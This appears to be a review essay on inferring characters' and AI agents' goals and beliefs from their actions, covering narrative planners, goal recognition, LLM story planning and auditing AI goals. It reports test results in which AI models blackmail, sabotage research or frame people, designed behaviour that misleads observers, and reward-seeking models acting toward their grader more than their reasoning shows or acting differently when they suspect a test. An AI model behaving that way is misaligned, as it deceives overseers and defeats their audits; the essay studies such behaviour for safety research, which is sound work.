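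Their other approach left out the temptation. In a set of conversations they call "difficult advice", a *user* has an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice in line with the constitution, Anthropic's document about how Claude should think and behave. The figures are averages over three tests, which gave the model a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

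| Training material for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount (tokens) | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None of these | – | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same, with ethical reasoning | about 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

In the second and third rows, the assistant does the right thing every time, but the same action can fit many goals. An assistant that doesn't sabotage a rival when it could might be honest, busy with something else, or unaware of the chance. The reasoning rules out some of these explanations, much as a motivating event does for readers of a planned story.

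The quality of the reasoning mattered too. The last step in making the advice conversations was to have Claude rewrite each answer using the relevant part of the constitution. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped this step, misbehaviour rose to 19%.

They also trained models on fiction. They suspected that Claude was treating the test as the opening of a dramatic story and behaving as AIs in science fiction tend to. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario wasn't named Claude, which supports this. So they generated stories in which an AI acts in line with the constitution, and trained a *base model* on 14 million tokens of them. A base model has learned to continue text but not yet to act as an assistant. The stories weren't about blackmail, but the resulting assistant misbehaved significantly less.

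A larger collection of stories and documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, but stories were only part of that mixture. The best evidence for their separate effect comes from adding about 12,000 stories that narrate the character's thoughts as it sets boundaries, copes with criticism and stays calm in difficult conversations. Adding them reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with the earlier documents alone. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the emphasis on good mental health was necessary, or whether any stories about a kind and ethical AI would have worked as well.

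Quixote extracts a list of approved steps for one task from stories and rewards the agent for taking them. Here the model instead learns to predict the text of the stories, in the hope that it picks up a character who will behave well in situations the stories never mention. The improvement survived later reinforcement learning, which is encouraging because that training could easily have undone it.

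There is good reason to prefer the indirect methods even where direct training gets the same score. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on temptations like those in the test, almost never blackmailed anyone. But that training had mostly made the test less informative, because in situations far from its training, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the broader, indirect methods.

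Kutasov and colleagues don't think their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit a badly written reward, so the merchant's loopholes still need closing. Their tests also cover a limited set of situations, and the training left a gap between the character and the model. Models answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked "what do you think", and the difference persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5.

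## Inferring goals and beliefs from what an agent does

Developers may try to train particular goals into an agent, but most of the evidence about whether it has them comes from what it then does. An observer has to infer goals from actions, and planners can help. Because a planner finds actions that would achieve a given goal, it can also check which goals would have led to the observed actions.

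### The cost of a detour

Ramírez and Geffner (2009), in *Plan Recognition as Planning*, start by assuming that the agent never wastes a move. A goal can explain the observed actions only if an optimal plan for that goal includes all of them in the order observed. In one example, someone is rearranging a pile of six lettered blocks to spell "year", "yeast" or "tray". Each word takes at least 14 moves. The observer sees three of the moves, and only "tray" can be spelled in 14 moves that include those three, so the word must be "tray".

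Real agents do waste moves, and a single unnecessary step can rule out every goal on the list. A year later, Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, replaced the yes-or-no test with a probability. For each goal *G*, a planner finds two costs. One is the cost of the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions *O*, and the other is the cost of the cheapest plan that doesn't. Let Δ be the first cost minus the second. Then

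P(*O* | *G*) = 1 / (1 + e^(βΔ))

where β is a positive number that says how strongly the agent prefers cheap plans. The observed actions are likely, given a goal, if they cost little extra on the way to it, and very likely if avoiding them would have cost more. Bayes' rule then multiplies this by how likely the goal was to begin with, and scales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose an agent moves around a grid one square at a time, never diagonally, and each move costs 1. Target M is three squares straight above the agent's starting square. Target L is two squares to the left of M, and target R is two squares to the right. All three are equally likely to be the agent's goal at first, and β is 1. (The idea comes from Ramírez and Geffner, but the distances are invented.) The agent moves up, then left.

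| Observed so far | Target | Cheapest plan with these moves | Cheapest plan without them | P(*O* given target) | Probability of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | M | 3 | 5 | 0.88 | 47% |
| | L | 5 | 5 | 0.50 | 27% |
| | R | 5 | 5 | 0.50 | 27% |
| Up, left | M | 5 | 3 | 0.12 | 16% |
| | L | 5 | 5 | 0.50 | 68% |
| | R | 7 | 5 | 0.12 | 16% |

The move up lies on a shortest route to all three targets, but it is still evidence for M, because an agent heading for L or R could have started sideways without taking a longer route, while an agent heading for M could not. After the move left, the 2009 test would leave only L. The newer calculation still gives M and R 16% each, because the agent may have made a mistake.

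The formula compares only the best plan that fits the observations with the best plan that doesn't. If four plans for a goal tie for best and only one fits the observations, the formula gives the observations a probability of one half, although counting plans would give one quarter. Ramírez and Geffner accept this as an approximation.

They tested the method on six kinds of problem. In the block-spelling problem, now with 20 possible words, the right word always ranked first or tied for first, even when the program was given only a tenth of the moves. About six words tied at that stage, and about two did once it had half the moves. The calculations took 20 minutes or more per problem. A planner that stops at the first plan it finds took under a minute, but it never ranked the right word first from a tenth of the moves.

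All of this assumes that the agent knows the true state of the world. Ramírez and Geffner's *Goal Recognition over POMDPs* later allowed for agents that can't see everything, but the observer still shares the agent's whole model of the situation except its goal. The method therefore doesn't help with someone like Jack, the gunman who was wrong about what was in the wagon.

### Agents that make mistakes

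Farrell and Ware (2020), in *Narrative Planning for Belief and Intention Recognition*, use a narrative planner to look for the beliefs as well as the goals. They don't assume that the agent is efficient or that it knows everything. The observer supplies a list of *candidates*, each of which combines a set of beliefs with a set of intentions. The program then does the following:

1. It adds one candidate's beliefs and intentions to the initial state.
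2. It generates sequences of actions that include all the observed ones in order, with others in between if necessary.
3. It checks which actions in each sequence are explained, in much the same sense as in Sabre.
4. After doing this for every candidate, it keeps those that explain the most observed actions. Among these, it keeps the ones that leave the fewest actions unexplained.

Plan length doesn't matter when inferring an agent's goals and beliefs, since a believable character may take a longer route than necessary. The inference may produce several candidate explanations. Even an observer who has seen every action may not be able to narrow them to one, because the plan that explains an action can include steps the agent never took.

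Farrell and Ware first tried this on an artificial world with three characters, three items and four rooms. Each character wants an item and loves one of the others, and characters can trade, lie, and be wrong about where things are. They generated 200 short stories, each from a known candidate, and made 855 partial stories from them by keeping only the beginning, only what happened in one room, or only what happened in front of one character. For each partial story, the program had to choose among ten candidates.

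The program narrowed the list to the right candidate alone in 242 cases and failed to exclude any of the ten in 22. With the full story, about two candidates remained on average. A single action was usually enough to reject more than half. The right candidate could never be rejected, because it had produced the story and so explained all of it. The test therefore measures how well the program rejects wrong candidates when the right one is on the list, which is an easier task than most observers face.

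The second test used people playing a police training simulation. A man with a knife stands on a porch, and the player is an officer who should get him to surrender. The man won't surrender while he can still attack, so the officer has to back off and take cover behind the police car. New players may not know that the car is safe, that approaching the man makes him want to attack, or that pointing a gun at him does too. Combining these possible beliefs with the possible goals, such as getting him to surrender or killing him, gave 48 candidates. Three trained raters watched 33 recordings and judged what each player had believed and wanted.

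| Recordings | What counted as agreement | Program | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 12 on which most raters agreed about every belief and goal | The program's set included the raters' answer | 8 of 12 | 17% |
| All 33 | The program's set included most of the candidates that the raters' judgements left open | 20 of 33 | 1% |

Farrell and Ware call these results "somewhat underwhelming". The raters agreed with one another only moderately, and nobody knew what the players had thought, so the figures measure agreement with human observers, who may have been wrong.

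Some players ordered the man to surrender several times, perhaps because the simulation gave no clear sign that he had heard. In the program's model, the first order always worked, so any repeated order counted as unexplained. As a result, candidates who wanted to kill the man often explained more of the actions than candidates who wanted him to surrender. The raters agreed that these players wanted a surrender, even in recordings that ended with the officer shooting him. A small error in the program's model of what the player could see had led it to mistake a player who wanted a surrender for one who wanted to kill.

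### Fitting goals to a script

Thespian, which Si, Marsella and Pynadath presented in 2005, helps an author turn a character's behaviour into goals. Good weights for those goals are hard to guess, so the author writes a few scripts instead. The program then looks for weights that would lead each character to choose, by itself, the actions it takes in the scripts.

At every point where a character acts, the scripted action has to be worth at least as much to the character as any alternative. What an action is worth is a weighted sum, so every such comparison sets a limit on the weights. Take the school bully again, who wants laughs with weight *w*₁ and wants to avoid punishment with weight *w*₂. (The scripts here are invented.) In one script, he teases his victim in front of a teacher who he thinks will punish him with probability 0.2, so

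*w*₁ − 0.2*w*₂ ≥ 0

In another, he holds back in front of a teacher he puts at 0.8, so

*w*₁ − 0.8*w*₂ ≤ 0

Together, these mean that *w*₁/*w*₂ lies between 0.2 and 0.8. Weights of 3 and 5 fit, but so do 1 and 4. A third script, in which he teases in front of a teacher he puts at 0.5, would raise the lower limit to 0.5 and exclude 1 and 4. No script could separate 3 and 5 from 30 and 50, because multiplying both weights by ten never changes a choice.

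*Inverse reinforcement learning* does much the same for agents that already exist. A program takes the behaviour and searches for a reward that would make it sensible. The same ambiguity appears in an extreme form, because a reward that is always zero makes every action equally good and so fits any behaviour. Researchers have to add a further assumption to get a useful answer.

A Thespian author has two advantages over someone studying an existing agent. If no weights fit, the author can rewrite the script or give the character another goal, whereas the observer can't change what a real agent did. The author also decides what the bully believes. Suppose a real bully teases in front of a teacher he wrongly thinks is lenient, and the observer assumes that he expects punishment with probability 0.8. The observer will conclude that *w*₁/*w*₂ is at least 0.8 and greatly overestimate how much the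 boy cares about laughs.

### What players are after

Open-ended games have too many actions for most planners to handle, and players explore so much that the length of a detour is weak evidence of where they are going. Researchers have therefore trained statistical models on records of play. Much of this work uses Crystal Island, an educational game in which the player investigates a disease outbreak at a remote research station.

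Mott, Lee and Lester (2006), in *Probabilistic Goal Recognition in Interactive Narrative Environments*, had 40 people play an early version with 20 possible goals. On-screen messages gave the players one goal at a time, so the researchers knew the right answers. Their simplest model ignores the order of events. For each goal, it multiplies how common the goal is by how often players with that goal did each of the things observed:

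P(*G*) × P(*O*₁ | *G*) × P(*O*₂ | *G*) × …

Each observation combines what the player did, where, and at what stage of the story. The model predicted the right goal 54.8% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. Two other, more elaborate models did slightly worse. By the end of a sequence of actions, the simplest model predicted the right goal in 83.7% of cases, and in those cases its prediction had settled on that goal about halfway through.

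People don't usually get their goals from on-screen messages. In *Goal Recognition with Markov Logic Networks for Player-Adaptive Games*, Ha, Rowe and colleagues (2011) used records from 137 school pupils who were told only to solve the mystery. Their model combines rules such as "this action suggests that goal" and learns from the data how much weight to give each rule. It chose correctly among seven goals 48.4% of the time, compared with 26.6% for always guessing the most common goal.

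It is less clear what the model was predicting. Ha and colleagues labelled every action with whichever of the seven goals the player achieved next. If a player set out for the laboratory but talked to the cook on the way, the actions leading up to that conversation would be labelled with the goal of talking to the cook. The researchers recognise that a player may act first and form the goal later, as when a player wanders into a building, sees somebody and decides to speak to them. Their labels can't distinguish these cases from ones where the player had the goal from the start.

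Later work on Crystal Island used plans that players drew up as the labels, which comes closer to recording what they wanted. *Language Model-Based Player Goal Recognition in Open-World Digital Games* (Kim, Goslen and colleagues, 2023) describes a small language model trained on records from 144 players. It did better than models that don't use language, and improved further when the researchers also gave it *counterevidence*, observations that rarely occur when a player has a particular goal. Counterevidence helps because much of what players do, such as walking about and opening doors, is compatible with almost any goal.

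Another way to get more evidence is to record where players look as well as what they do. Min, Mott and colleagues (2017), in *Multimodal Goal Recognition in Open-World Digital Games*, fitted players' laptops with eye trackers and logged every object they looked at for more than a quarter of a second. A model recognised players' goals earlier and more accurately with this information.

Some goals leave few traces. A player may only want to find something out, such as who committed a crime, and learning the answer doesn't change the game's world. Siler and Ware adapted a classical goal recognition method to such goals in *Knowledge Goal Recognition for Interactive Narratives*, but the method often rejected the player's actual goal.

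### Movements chosen for the audience

People infer goals from very little. In 1944 the psychologists Heider and Simmel made a 90-second film of simple shapes moving about, and nearly everyone who sees it attributes beliefs, desires and even morals to the shapes. Cognitive scientists, beginning with Baker and colleagues, have modelled this ability as *inverse planning*. An observer imagines how someone with each possible goal would plan, and applies Bayes' rule:

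P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

The better an action serves a goal, the more strongly it suggests that goal. This is close to Ramírez and Geffner's calculation, but here it models the human observer.

Someone who knows how observers reason can choose actions that lead them to a particular conclusion. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (Chandra, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a baby who might want candy or a cupcake. If the baby crawls south, it probably wants the candy, though the cupcake is still possible. An actor playing a baby who wants the cupcake might therefore go west, a less efficient route that leaves no doubt about the goal.

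The main experiment places a robot and a living cube of cheese in a kitchen with a pink tile and a green tile. The cheese's attempts to move succeed only 60% of the time, but the robot can push it. Each may want to reach one of the tiles. The robot may also want the cheese to reach its tile, want it to fail, or not care.

To show a helpful robot, Chandra and colleagues' program searches for the animation that makes a simulated viewer most confident, at every moment, that the robot is helping. In the animation it finds, the cheese struggles towards the pink tile, and the robot pushes it there and steps back. The more obvious method is to give the robot the goal of helping and let it act as well as it can, but this can produce an animation in which the robot looks indifferent, because the cheese reaches its tile without any help and the robot goes to a tile of its own.

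They made 20 animations of each attitude with each method and showed a selection to 98 people. The figures are the average share of viewers who recognised the intended attitude.

| Intended attitude | Movements chosen for the viewer | Movements that best serve the robot's goals |
|---|---|---|
| Helping | 73% | 6% |
| Hindering | 62% | 29% |
| Indifferent | 73% | 75% |

The comparison somewhat favors the new method, because the program could choose where everyone started and when the cheese's attempts to move succeeded, while the ordinary animations began at random, often in situations where a helpful robot had nothing to do. Even so, the 6% result shows that an agent can have a goal, act on it well, and give observers almost no sign of it.

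In the successful animations, the program chooses the robot's moves based on what viewers will conclude from them, not by working out how to get the cheese to its tile. In one, the robot seems helpful for the first half, then keeps pushing and traps the cheese against a wall.

A second experiment tested whether animation could give viewers a false impression. A hopping figure drags a box up a hill, and in some animations the program makes the figure pretend that a light box is heavy. The 35 viewers judged this box heavier than an equally light one 95.7% of the time, and heavier than a box five times its weight 68.6% of the time.

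So behaviour can be designed to make an observer attribute a goal or a difficulty that isn't there. On the grid, an agent that wants to reach M can deliberately step left, which adds two moves but makes L look four times as likely as M. The same techniques have honest uses. Persiani and Hellström, in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, choose plans that distinguish an agent's real goal from its rivals as clearly as possible, which can help people work alongside a robot. Chandra and colleagues also mention work on agents that deliberately fool hostile observers about what they want. Honest and deceptive displays differ in whether the agent has the goal it displays, and its movements alone may not reveal this. Training that rewards an AI agent for how its behaviour looks to a judge could also produce such a display without the agent planning it.

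### One walk, three explanations

Behaviour can fail to reveal an agent's goal even when nobody is performing. *Don't Give Me That Story!* (Farrell, 2022) describes a story that a planner might produce if it doesn't model characters' beliefs. Ann wants coffee and walks to a coffee shop. Meanwhile, her friend Bob leaves some on her desk. She walks out of the shop without buying anything, goes back to her desk and drinks Bob's coffee. The story is faulty because Ann had no way of knowing the coffee was there, though readers can repair it by imagining that Bob phoned her.

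Suppose an observer sees only Ann's walk to the shop and back. At least three combinations of goal and belief explain it equally well. The last three columns show what she would do if something else happened just as she was about to leave the shop.

| What Ann wants | What she believes as she leaves | A friend offers to lend her money | She hears that there is no coffee on her desk | She hears that Bob has gone home |
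|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | Bob has left some on her desk | Walks back | Buys coffee in the shop | Walks back |
| Coffee | Her purse is on her desk | Buys coffee in the shop | Walks back | Walks back |
| To talk to Bob | Bob is at her desk | Walks back | Walks back | Phones him |

Each combination makes every step of the walk reasonable. If the walk is equally likely under all three, Bayes' rule leaves the observer's beliefs unchanged. Watching Ann make the same walk ten more times in the same circumstances wouldn't help, because the three explanations would predict the same actions every time. The observer needs a situation in which they predict different actions, and each of the last three columns supplies one. Her behavior at her desk is less decisive, since in any of the three cases she might drink the coffee once she finds it there. But if she picked up her purse and went straight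 back to the shop, that would strongly suggest the second explanation. All three events change what Ann believes or can do, and researchers can sometimes change an AI model's beliefs to distinguish between explanations in the same way.

Earlier events can also help distinguish between explanations of an action. Chandra and colleagues made two versions of a scene that ends with the robot pushing the cheese away from both tiles. In one, a table blocks the short way to the pink tile, so the push helps the cheese go round the table. In the other, the cheese was heading straight for the tile, so the same push obstructs it.

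In one of the police recordings, a real player, as the officer, walks up to the man, draws a gun, steps back, approaches again, points the gun and fires. Four candidate explanations fit these actions equally well. In all four, the officer wanted the man to surrender and didn't know that distance and cover would help. They differed in whether the officer wanted to avoid being threatened and whether the officer knew that pointing a gun would provoke the man. The raters chose the explanation in which the officer wanted to avoid being threatened but didn't know that pointing the gun would provoke the man.

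Farrell and Ware deliberately don't say how to break such ties, because the choice depends on what the answer is for. One could prefer the simplest candidate. A tutoring program might do better to assume as many misconceptions as possible, so that it doesn't skip anything the player still has to learn. A police trainer might assume good intentions unless every candidate rules them out. These rules can lead to different answers from the same recording.

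The hardest pair to separate is an agent that wants to help and an agent that helps only because it believes someone is watching.

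## Language models as planners and judges of motive

Farrell and Ware's program could choose only among explanations that somebody had written for it beforehand. A language model told that Ann left a coffee shop without buying anything can suggest that she forgot her purse, even though nobody has written that explanation or defined purses, shops or coffee for it. Whether such suggestions can replace an explicit record of goals and beliefs depends on how often they are right and whether people can tell which ones are right.

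### Old problems, newer solvers

*Can LLMs Generate Good Stories?* (Wang and Kreminski, 2025) tests six language models on three classic planning problems. In the first, a secret agent has to get past guards and kill a mastermind, and each step only has to be possible. In the other two, the Aladdin and Western stories, the characters also need motives. The Western must also contain a conflict.

The prompt described the characters, the starting state, the author goal, and every available action with its preconditions and effects. Where motives mattered, it also explained in ordinary language what counts as a motivated plan. The model wrote a plan, and a logic solver checked it. Each model had 30 attempts at each problem.

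| Model | Secret agent | Aladdin | Western |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 13 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 | 0 | 2 |
| o1-mini | 28 | 0 | 6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 30 | 15 | 6 |
| o1 | 30 | 14 | 20 |

Most of o1's failed Aladdin plans were possible but poorly motivated. In one, Aladdin kills the dragon because it threatens him, then takes the lamp and casts a spell for no valid reason. The failed plans often relied on motives that no event in the story had established, even though the prompt forbade this. But o1 rarely invented facts about the world, such as a path that wasn't on the secret agent's map.

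Wang and Kreminski suspect that this comes from the training data, since stories mostly show what characters do and leave many of their reasons unstated. Riedl and Young's readers also filled in missing motives. Filling in motives is a good way to read a story, but it causes errors when the task is to use only the recorded motives.

The plans for the Western went wrong in a different way. The definition of conflict allows two unexecuted steps to clash, and Wang and Kreminski hadn't required such steps to be possible. In larger versions of the problem, where several people need medicine from the same store, some of o1's plans had characters merely intend to take the medicine, which counted as a conflict without anyone making the journey. Other plans had a snake bite the same man repeatedly in an attempt to create a shortage. The fault lies mainly in the written rules, as it did with the merchant's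 utility function.

Even the successes don't show that the models could identify the right motives. The solver checked only whether some valid set of motives fitted the plan, and the models didn't have to supply the right set.

All six models in the table are long out of date, so their results don't show what current models can do. Nobody seems to have published a rerun with 2026 models, and the newer evidence is about related skills. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* had models narrate 100 stories based on film plots while a simulated player tried to derail them. With GPT-5.2, the best of the six models it tested, 42% of the stories were still free of contradictions after 20 turns. The test covers facts and plot, not motives, but one typical failure involves motives too. The narrator has a character identify the villain before the character could know who it is, which is the same fault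 as having Ann walk back to coffee she couldn't have known about.

*NormGym* (2026) tests whether agents can work out a social rule by interacting with others. In one example, Claude Opus 5 correctly worked out that a queue bends to the left, but also added two unsupported rules about the exit route and areas to keep out of. A much newer model can therefore still infer rules without evidence, though one example isn't enough to tell how common this is.

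### Halberd

Sabre spends most of its effort searching for a plan that explains each action. In Halberd, Senanayake, Ware and Birchmeier (2026), in *Narrative Planning Using LLMs as a Model of Action Believability*, replace those searches with a question to a language model. At each state, the program does the following:

1. It finds every action whose preconditions hold.
2. It describes in English the characters' goals, the story so far, the current situation (including who believes what), and the possible actions.
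3. It asks the model which actions make sense for the characters who would take them, with a one-sentence reason for each.
4. It discards the other actions and continues the search from those that remain.

The search for the author goal works as it does in Sabre, so the model can't introduce a new object or have a dead character speak.

Senanayake and colleagues tried four open models, all small by current standards, on five problems, including the medicine game. They aimed to get five stories for each problem. Then they ran a program that, for each action, searched for a Sabre-style explanation for every character who had to consent to it.

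| Model | Stories found, out of 25 | Explanations Sabre could supply | The same, medicine game only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) | 22 | 70% | 38% |
| Qwen 3 (8 billion) | 20 | 73% | 50% |
| Qwen 3 MoE (30 billion) | 22 | 73% | 55% |
| GPT-OSS (117 billion) | 21 | 85% | 81% |

GPT-OSS was the largest of the four models and the only one that reasoned at length before answering, so it's unclear whether its size or its reasoning helped. The missing stories probably result from wrong rejections. If the model rules out an action that every solution needs, more searching won't find a solution.

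Halberd also failed to save time. With Qwen 3 MoE, it visited about 5,000 states, compared with Sabre's 7.4 million, but it took six hours and Sabre took three. Each question to the model took several seconds, so faster models would change this result.

The 70 to 85% isn't a measure of accuracy, because some of the actions that Sabre couldn't explain may have been sensible. For example, Sabre can't explain why the merchant would run from a bandit, whereas a language model can accept it as obvious. Senanayake and colleagues therefore also asked people.

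In the first study, about 50 people read stories by either Sabre or the Qwen 3 MoE version of Halberd and marked the actions that didn't make sense. They marked 21% of Sabre's actions and 32% of Halberd's. But the readers hardly agreed with one another. Their average agreement scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.17, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. No program can closely match judgments that vary this much, and a difference of 11 percentage points is weak evidence that one planner is better.

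In the second study, another group of about 50 readers compared pairs of stories, one from each planner, and chose the one that made more sense. They chose Sabre's story 90 times and Halberd's 89 times, but the totals were close only because two strong preferences cancelled out. Readers preferred Sabre's story by 32 to 12 in a set of crime mysteries, and Halberd's by 31 to 12 in the problem about lovers. In the first study, however, readers had rejected more of Halberd's actions in the lovers problem, 28% compared with 18%. A story can evidently contain more odd actions and still make more sense as a whole. Readers in the first study also had no way to report that a step was missing.

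### Judging reasons

Halberd's model gives a reason for every action it accepts, but the planner uses only its list of accepted actions. The reasons are useful only if someone can tell good ones from bad ones, and researchers increasingly leave this to another language model.

*Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) describes how a language model can fail as a judge of motive. Its agents play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses. A model and three people judged whether the agents' reasoning was consistent. The people marked down incoherent justifications, but the model passed them as long as the rules allowed the final proposal.

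A more detailed rubric may help. *EvolvingWorld* (2026) uses a rubric that counts it as a serious flaw if a character thinks one thing and does the opposite without justification, or if a strong motive such as revenge appears once and then vanishes. Any change of motive must come from a significant event in the scene. This rule is similar to IPOCL's requirement that an event must give a character each goal, but here a language model applies the rule by reading the text. The judge also receives a written list of the character's motivations to compare with the behaviour.

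NormGym's judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, had an even easier task, because it was given the true rule and only had to rate from 1 to 7 how well an agent had described it. Human raters generally agreed with its ratings, but they saw the model's rating and rationale before giving their own view, which probably drew them towards agreement.

In both designs, the judge depends on an explicit statement of the right answer. A model that judges motives therefore still needs someone to write the motives down, unless plausibility is all that matters.

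### Characters that state their own motives

Another approach is to have the language model that plays a character generate the character's goals. In *Who and Where Am I?* (2026), a language model starts from a character's profile and a description of its surroundings, produces a desire such as "I want to eat", and turns it into an intention such as going to the kitchen to cook a steak. The terms "desire" and "intention" come from the tradition of Bratman and of Rao and Georgeff. But the paper defines an intention as the plan for the current moment, and its definition lacks Cohen and Levesque's condition for when an agent may give up a goal.

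In *ToM-agent*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) added guesses about the other party's beliefs, desires and intentions. One agent talks from a set of these that a model has drawn from a real conversation. The other keeps its three best guesses about them and, unlike Sabre's characters, gives each a level of confidence. It predicts what its partner will say next, compares the prediction with the actual reply, and revises the guesses.

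After 100 conversations, human annotators compared the guesses with the originals. The method usually improved the guesses, but no score for GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, both now very old models, reached 0.6 out of 1. The researchers also struggled to make a model express unusual personal beliefs, because its answers kept reverting to common sense. They dealt with this by asking for beliefs with the opposite meaning. A storyteller would have the same problem with Jack the gunman, who has to go on believing that the money is in the wagon.

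A stated belief explains an action only if the model acts on it. Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* with three open models of 8 to 70 billion parameters. Each model played a person with $10 who could send some of it to a stranger. The amount sent would triple, and the stranger would decide how much to return. Before the game, the researchers asked the model how various traits would affect people's trust or the amount they sent. For openness to experience, the predicted order almost always matched the order in play exactly. For education, the predicted order tended towards the reverse of the order in play, with every model and every way of asking. Consistency tended to get worse when the researchers instructed the models to hold beliefs that differed from their own, which could make it harder for a writer to create a character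 who acts on a mistaken belief.

Newer models do much better. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked each model 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: kidney disease, the results of social science experiments, and the party game Werewolf. The Werewolf questions included how likely it was that a certain player was the werewolf and whether the model would vote to eliminate that player. They used some of the answers to estimate a single number for how strongly the model believed something, then used that number to predict the other answers. For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order about 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models.

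This is good evidence that a single belief can account for many of a capable model's decisions. It doesn't show whether the model's goals are equally stable, because the prompts set the decision and many also specified how bad each kind of mistake would be. Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's beliefs change as it reasons, so it may not act on the belief it states at the start.

### One model for each character and one for the author

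Several recent systems assign the characters and the author to separate language models, much as the Oz project assigned them to separate programs. *Steering Narrative Agents Through a Dynamic Cognitive Framework for Guided Emergent Storytelling* (Yang, Gross and Wampfler, 2025) describes DiriGent, in which each character has ideal worlds, like those of Kybartas and colleagues, and a belief about the actual world. A language model identifies where the two differ, and the difference motivates the character. Senanayake and colleagues explain that each character's model suggests actions the character wants to take, and the author's model chooses the one that is best for the story.

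DiriGent steers the plot by changing the world so that the difference grows. If the author wants a loyal servant to rebel, the system could have his master break a promise, which gives the servant a reason to rebel without anyone editing his values. In an evaluation with five story prompts, model judges and people rated the characters' motivation and development significantly better than in the comparison systems, and the stories still followed the intended plot.

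How much an author's model should interfere is a matter of taste, and *EvoSpark* (2026) makes it adjustable. Its director can enforce a detailed tree of events, require only certain milestones, or drop the plot and leave the story to the characters.

When language models play autonomous characters, the story can lose nearly everything the author planned. In *Creating Hybrid Interactive Narrative Systems with LLM*, the manager that gave players the most agency ran each character on GPT-5 mini with a profile and a motivation. It scored 0.04 for preserving the author's intent, while a manager without autonomous characters scored 0.47. The measure is harsh, because any event a model makes up lowers the score even if it suits the story. Even so, characters with their own motives mostly didn't end up in the scenes the author had planned.

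That system rejects any event whose preconditions don't hold. The system in *Authoring for Living Worlds* (2026) likewise sends each step from its director model to a program that tracks the state of the world and returns the reason for any rejection, so the director can try again. The system represents motives much more loosely. After a scene is finished, another model can add free-text labels such as "motivates" between events. Such a label means the model classified one event as giving a character a reason for another, but it doesn't specify what the character wanted or how the action would help.

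### What the missing plan would have contained

Language models can recognise far more reasons for acting than Sabre can. They can interpret fear, pity, politeness and habit without anyone assigning numbers to them, even in worlds that no author has formalised. This may well be enough for entertainment, since readers were as happy with Halberd's stories as with Sabre's.

Suppose a model accepts that the merchant gives Tom the medicine for free "because she feels sorry for him". The merchant's only recorded goal is to have coins without being a criminal, so the model has invented a motive, as o1 did for Aladdin, even though most readers would find it natural. The planner doesn't store the pity anywhere, so two scenes later it may have the same merchant refuse medicine to a dying child. A Sabre explanation would have included her plan, the state she believed the world was in and the utility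 she expected, each of which a second program could check. It would also show that her reason for selling depends on her belief that Tom has a coin.

Someone could still test Halberd's model by changing that belief in the prompt and asking again. The test is useful, but each answer covers only the case in the prompt, and the model may be responding to some other detail of the wording. A rejection by the model is even weaker evidence. Sabre rejects an action only after searching every plan up to a certain length and finding none that works, while the model may have missed one.

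These two approaches can work together. Senanayake and colleagues' checking program only has to explain the actions in a finished story, not every action a planner considers. A language model could therefore propose the story, and a person could review whatever the checker fails to explain and decide whether the model made up a motive or Sabre's definition of a reason is too narrow. With GPT-OSS, the person would have had to review 15 of 102 explanations.

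## Auditing the goals of AI agents

An agent that wants to be honest keeps its promises, and so does an agent that wants high marks and believes that honesty earns them. The two behave alike until something changes that belief, so an auditor could find out which kind an agent is by making it believe that high marks depend on something else.

One argument for auditing agents this way comes from narrative planners, but each of its steps faces an objection that a storyworld's author never has to deal with.

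| Step in the argument | Objection when the agent is an AI |
|---|---|
| An action is evidence of a goal only in combination with a belief | The agent may have no stable goal |
| An auditor can list the rival pairs of goal and belief | The reasons the agent gives may not be the ones that moved it |
| The pairs predict different behaviour once the agent's beliefs change | The agent may suspect a test and act on that suspicion |
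| So the auditor should change the beliefs and watch what the agent does | The agent may be playing a character whose goals are not the system's |

### How serious the objections are

Sabre's merchant has the same utility function in every scene, but a language model may try to please the user in conversation and try to score well when it writes code. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards, where a grader is whatever process scores the model's work. To allow for differences between situations, the paper limits its claims and treats reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular kind of situation. This is reasonable, but it means that an audit of coding tasks is only weak evidence about other situations.

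An auditor can look for rival explanations in the agent's written reasoning, but that reasoning is incomplete. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two versions of OpenAI's o3 model wrote about the grader in 30 to 32% of runs but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42%. So the auditor also has to consider explanations the agent never mentions, and treat the agent's own explanation as one candidate among several.

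A model's suspicion that it is being tested is harder to deal with. The easiest way to change a model's beliefs is to tell it something in the prompt, but a capable model may recognise this as a test. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, a model chose the user's preference over the grader's because it thought that graders would reward this. An auditor who saw only the action would have counted it as loyalty to the user.

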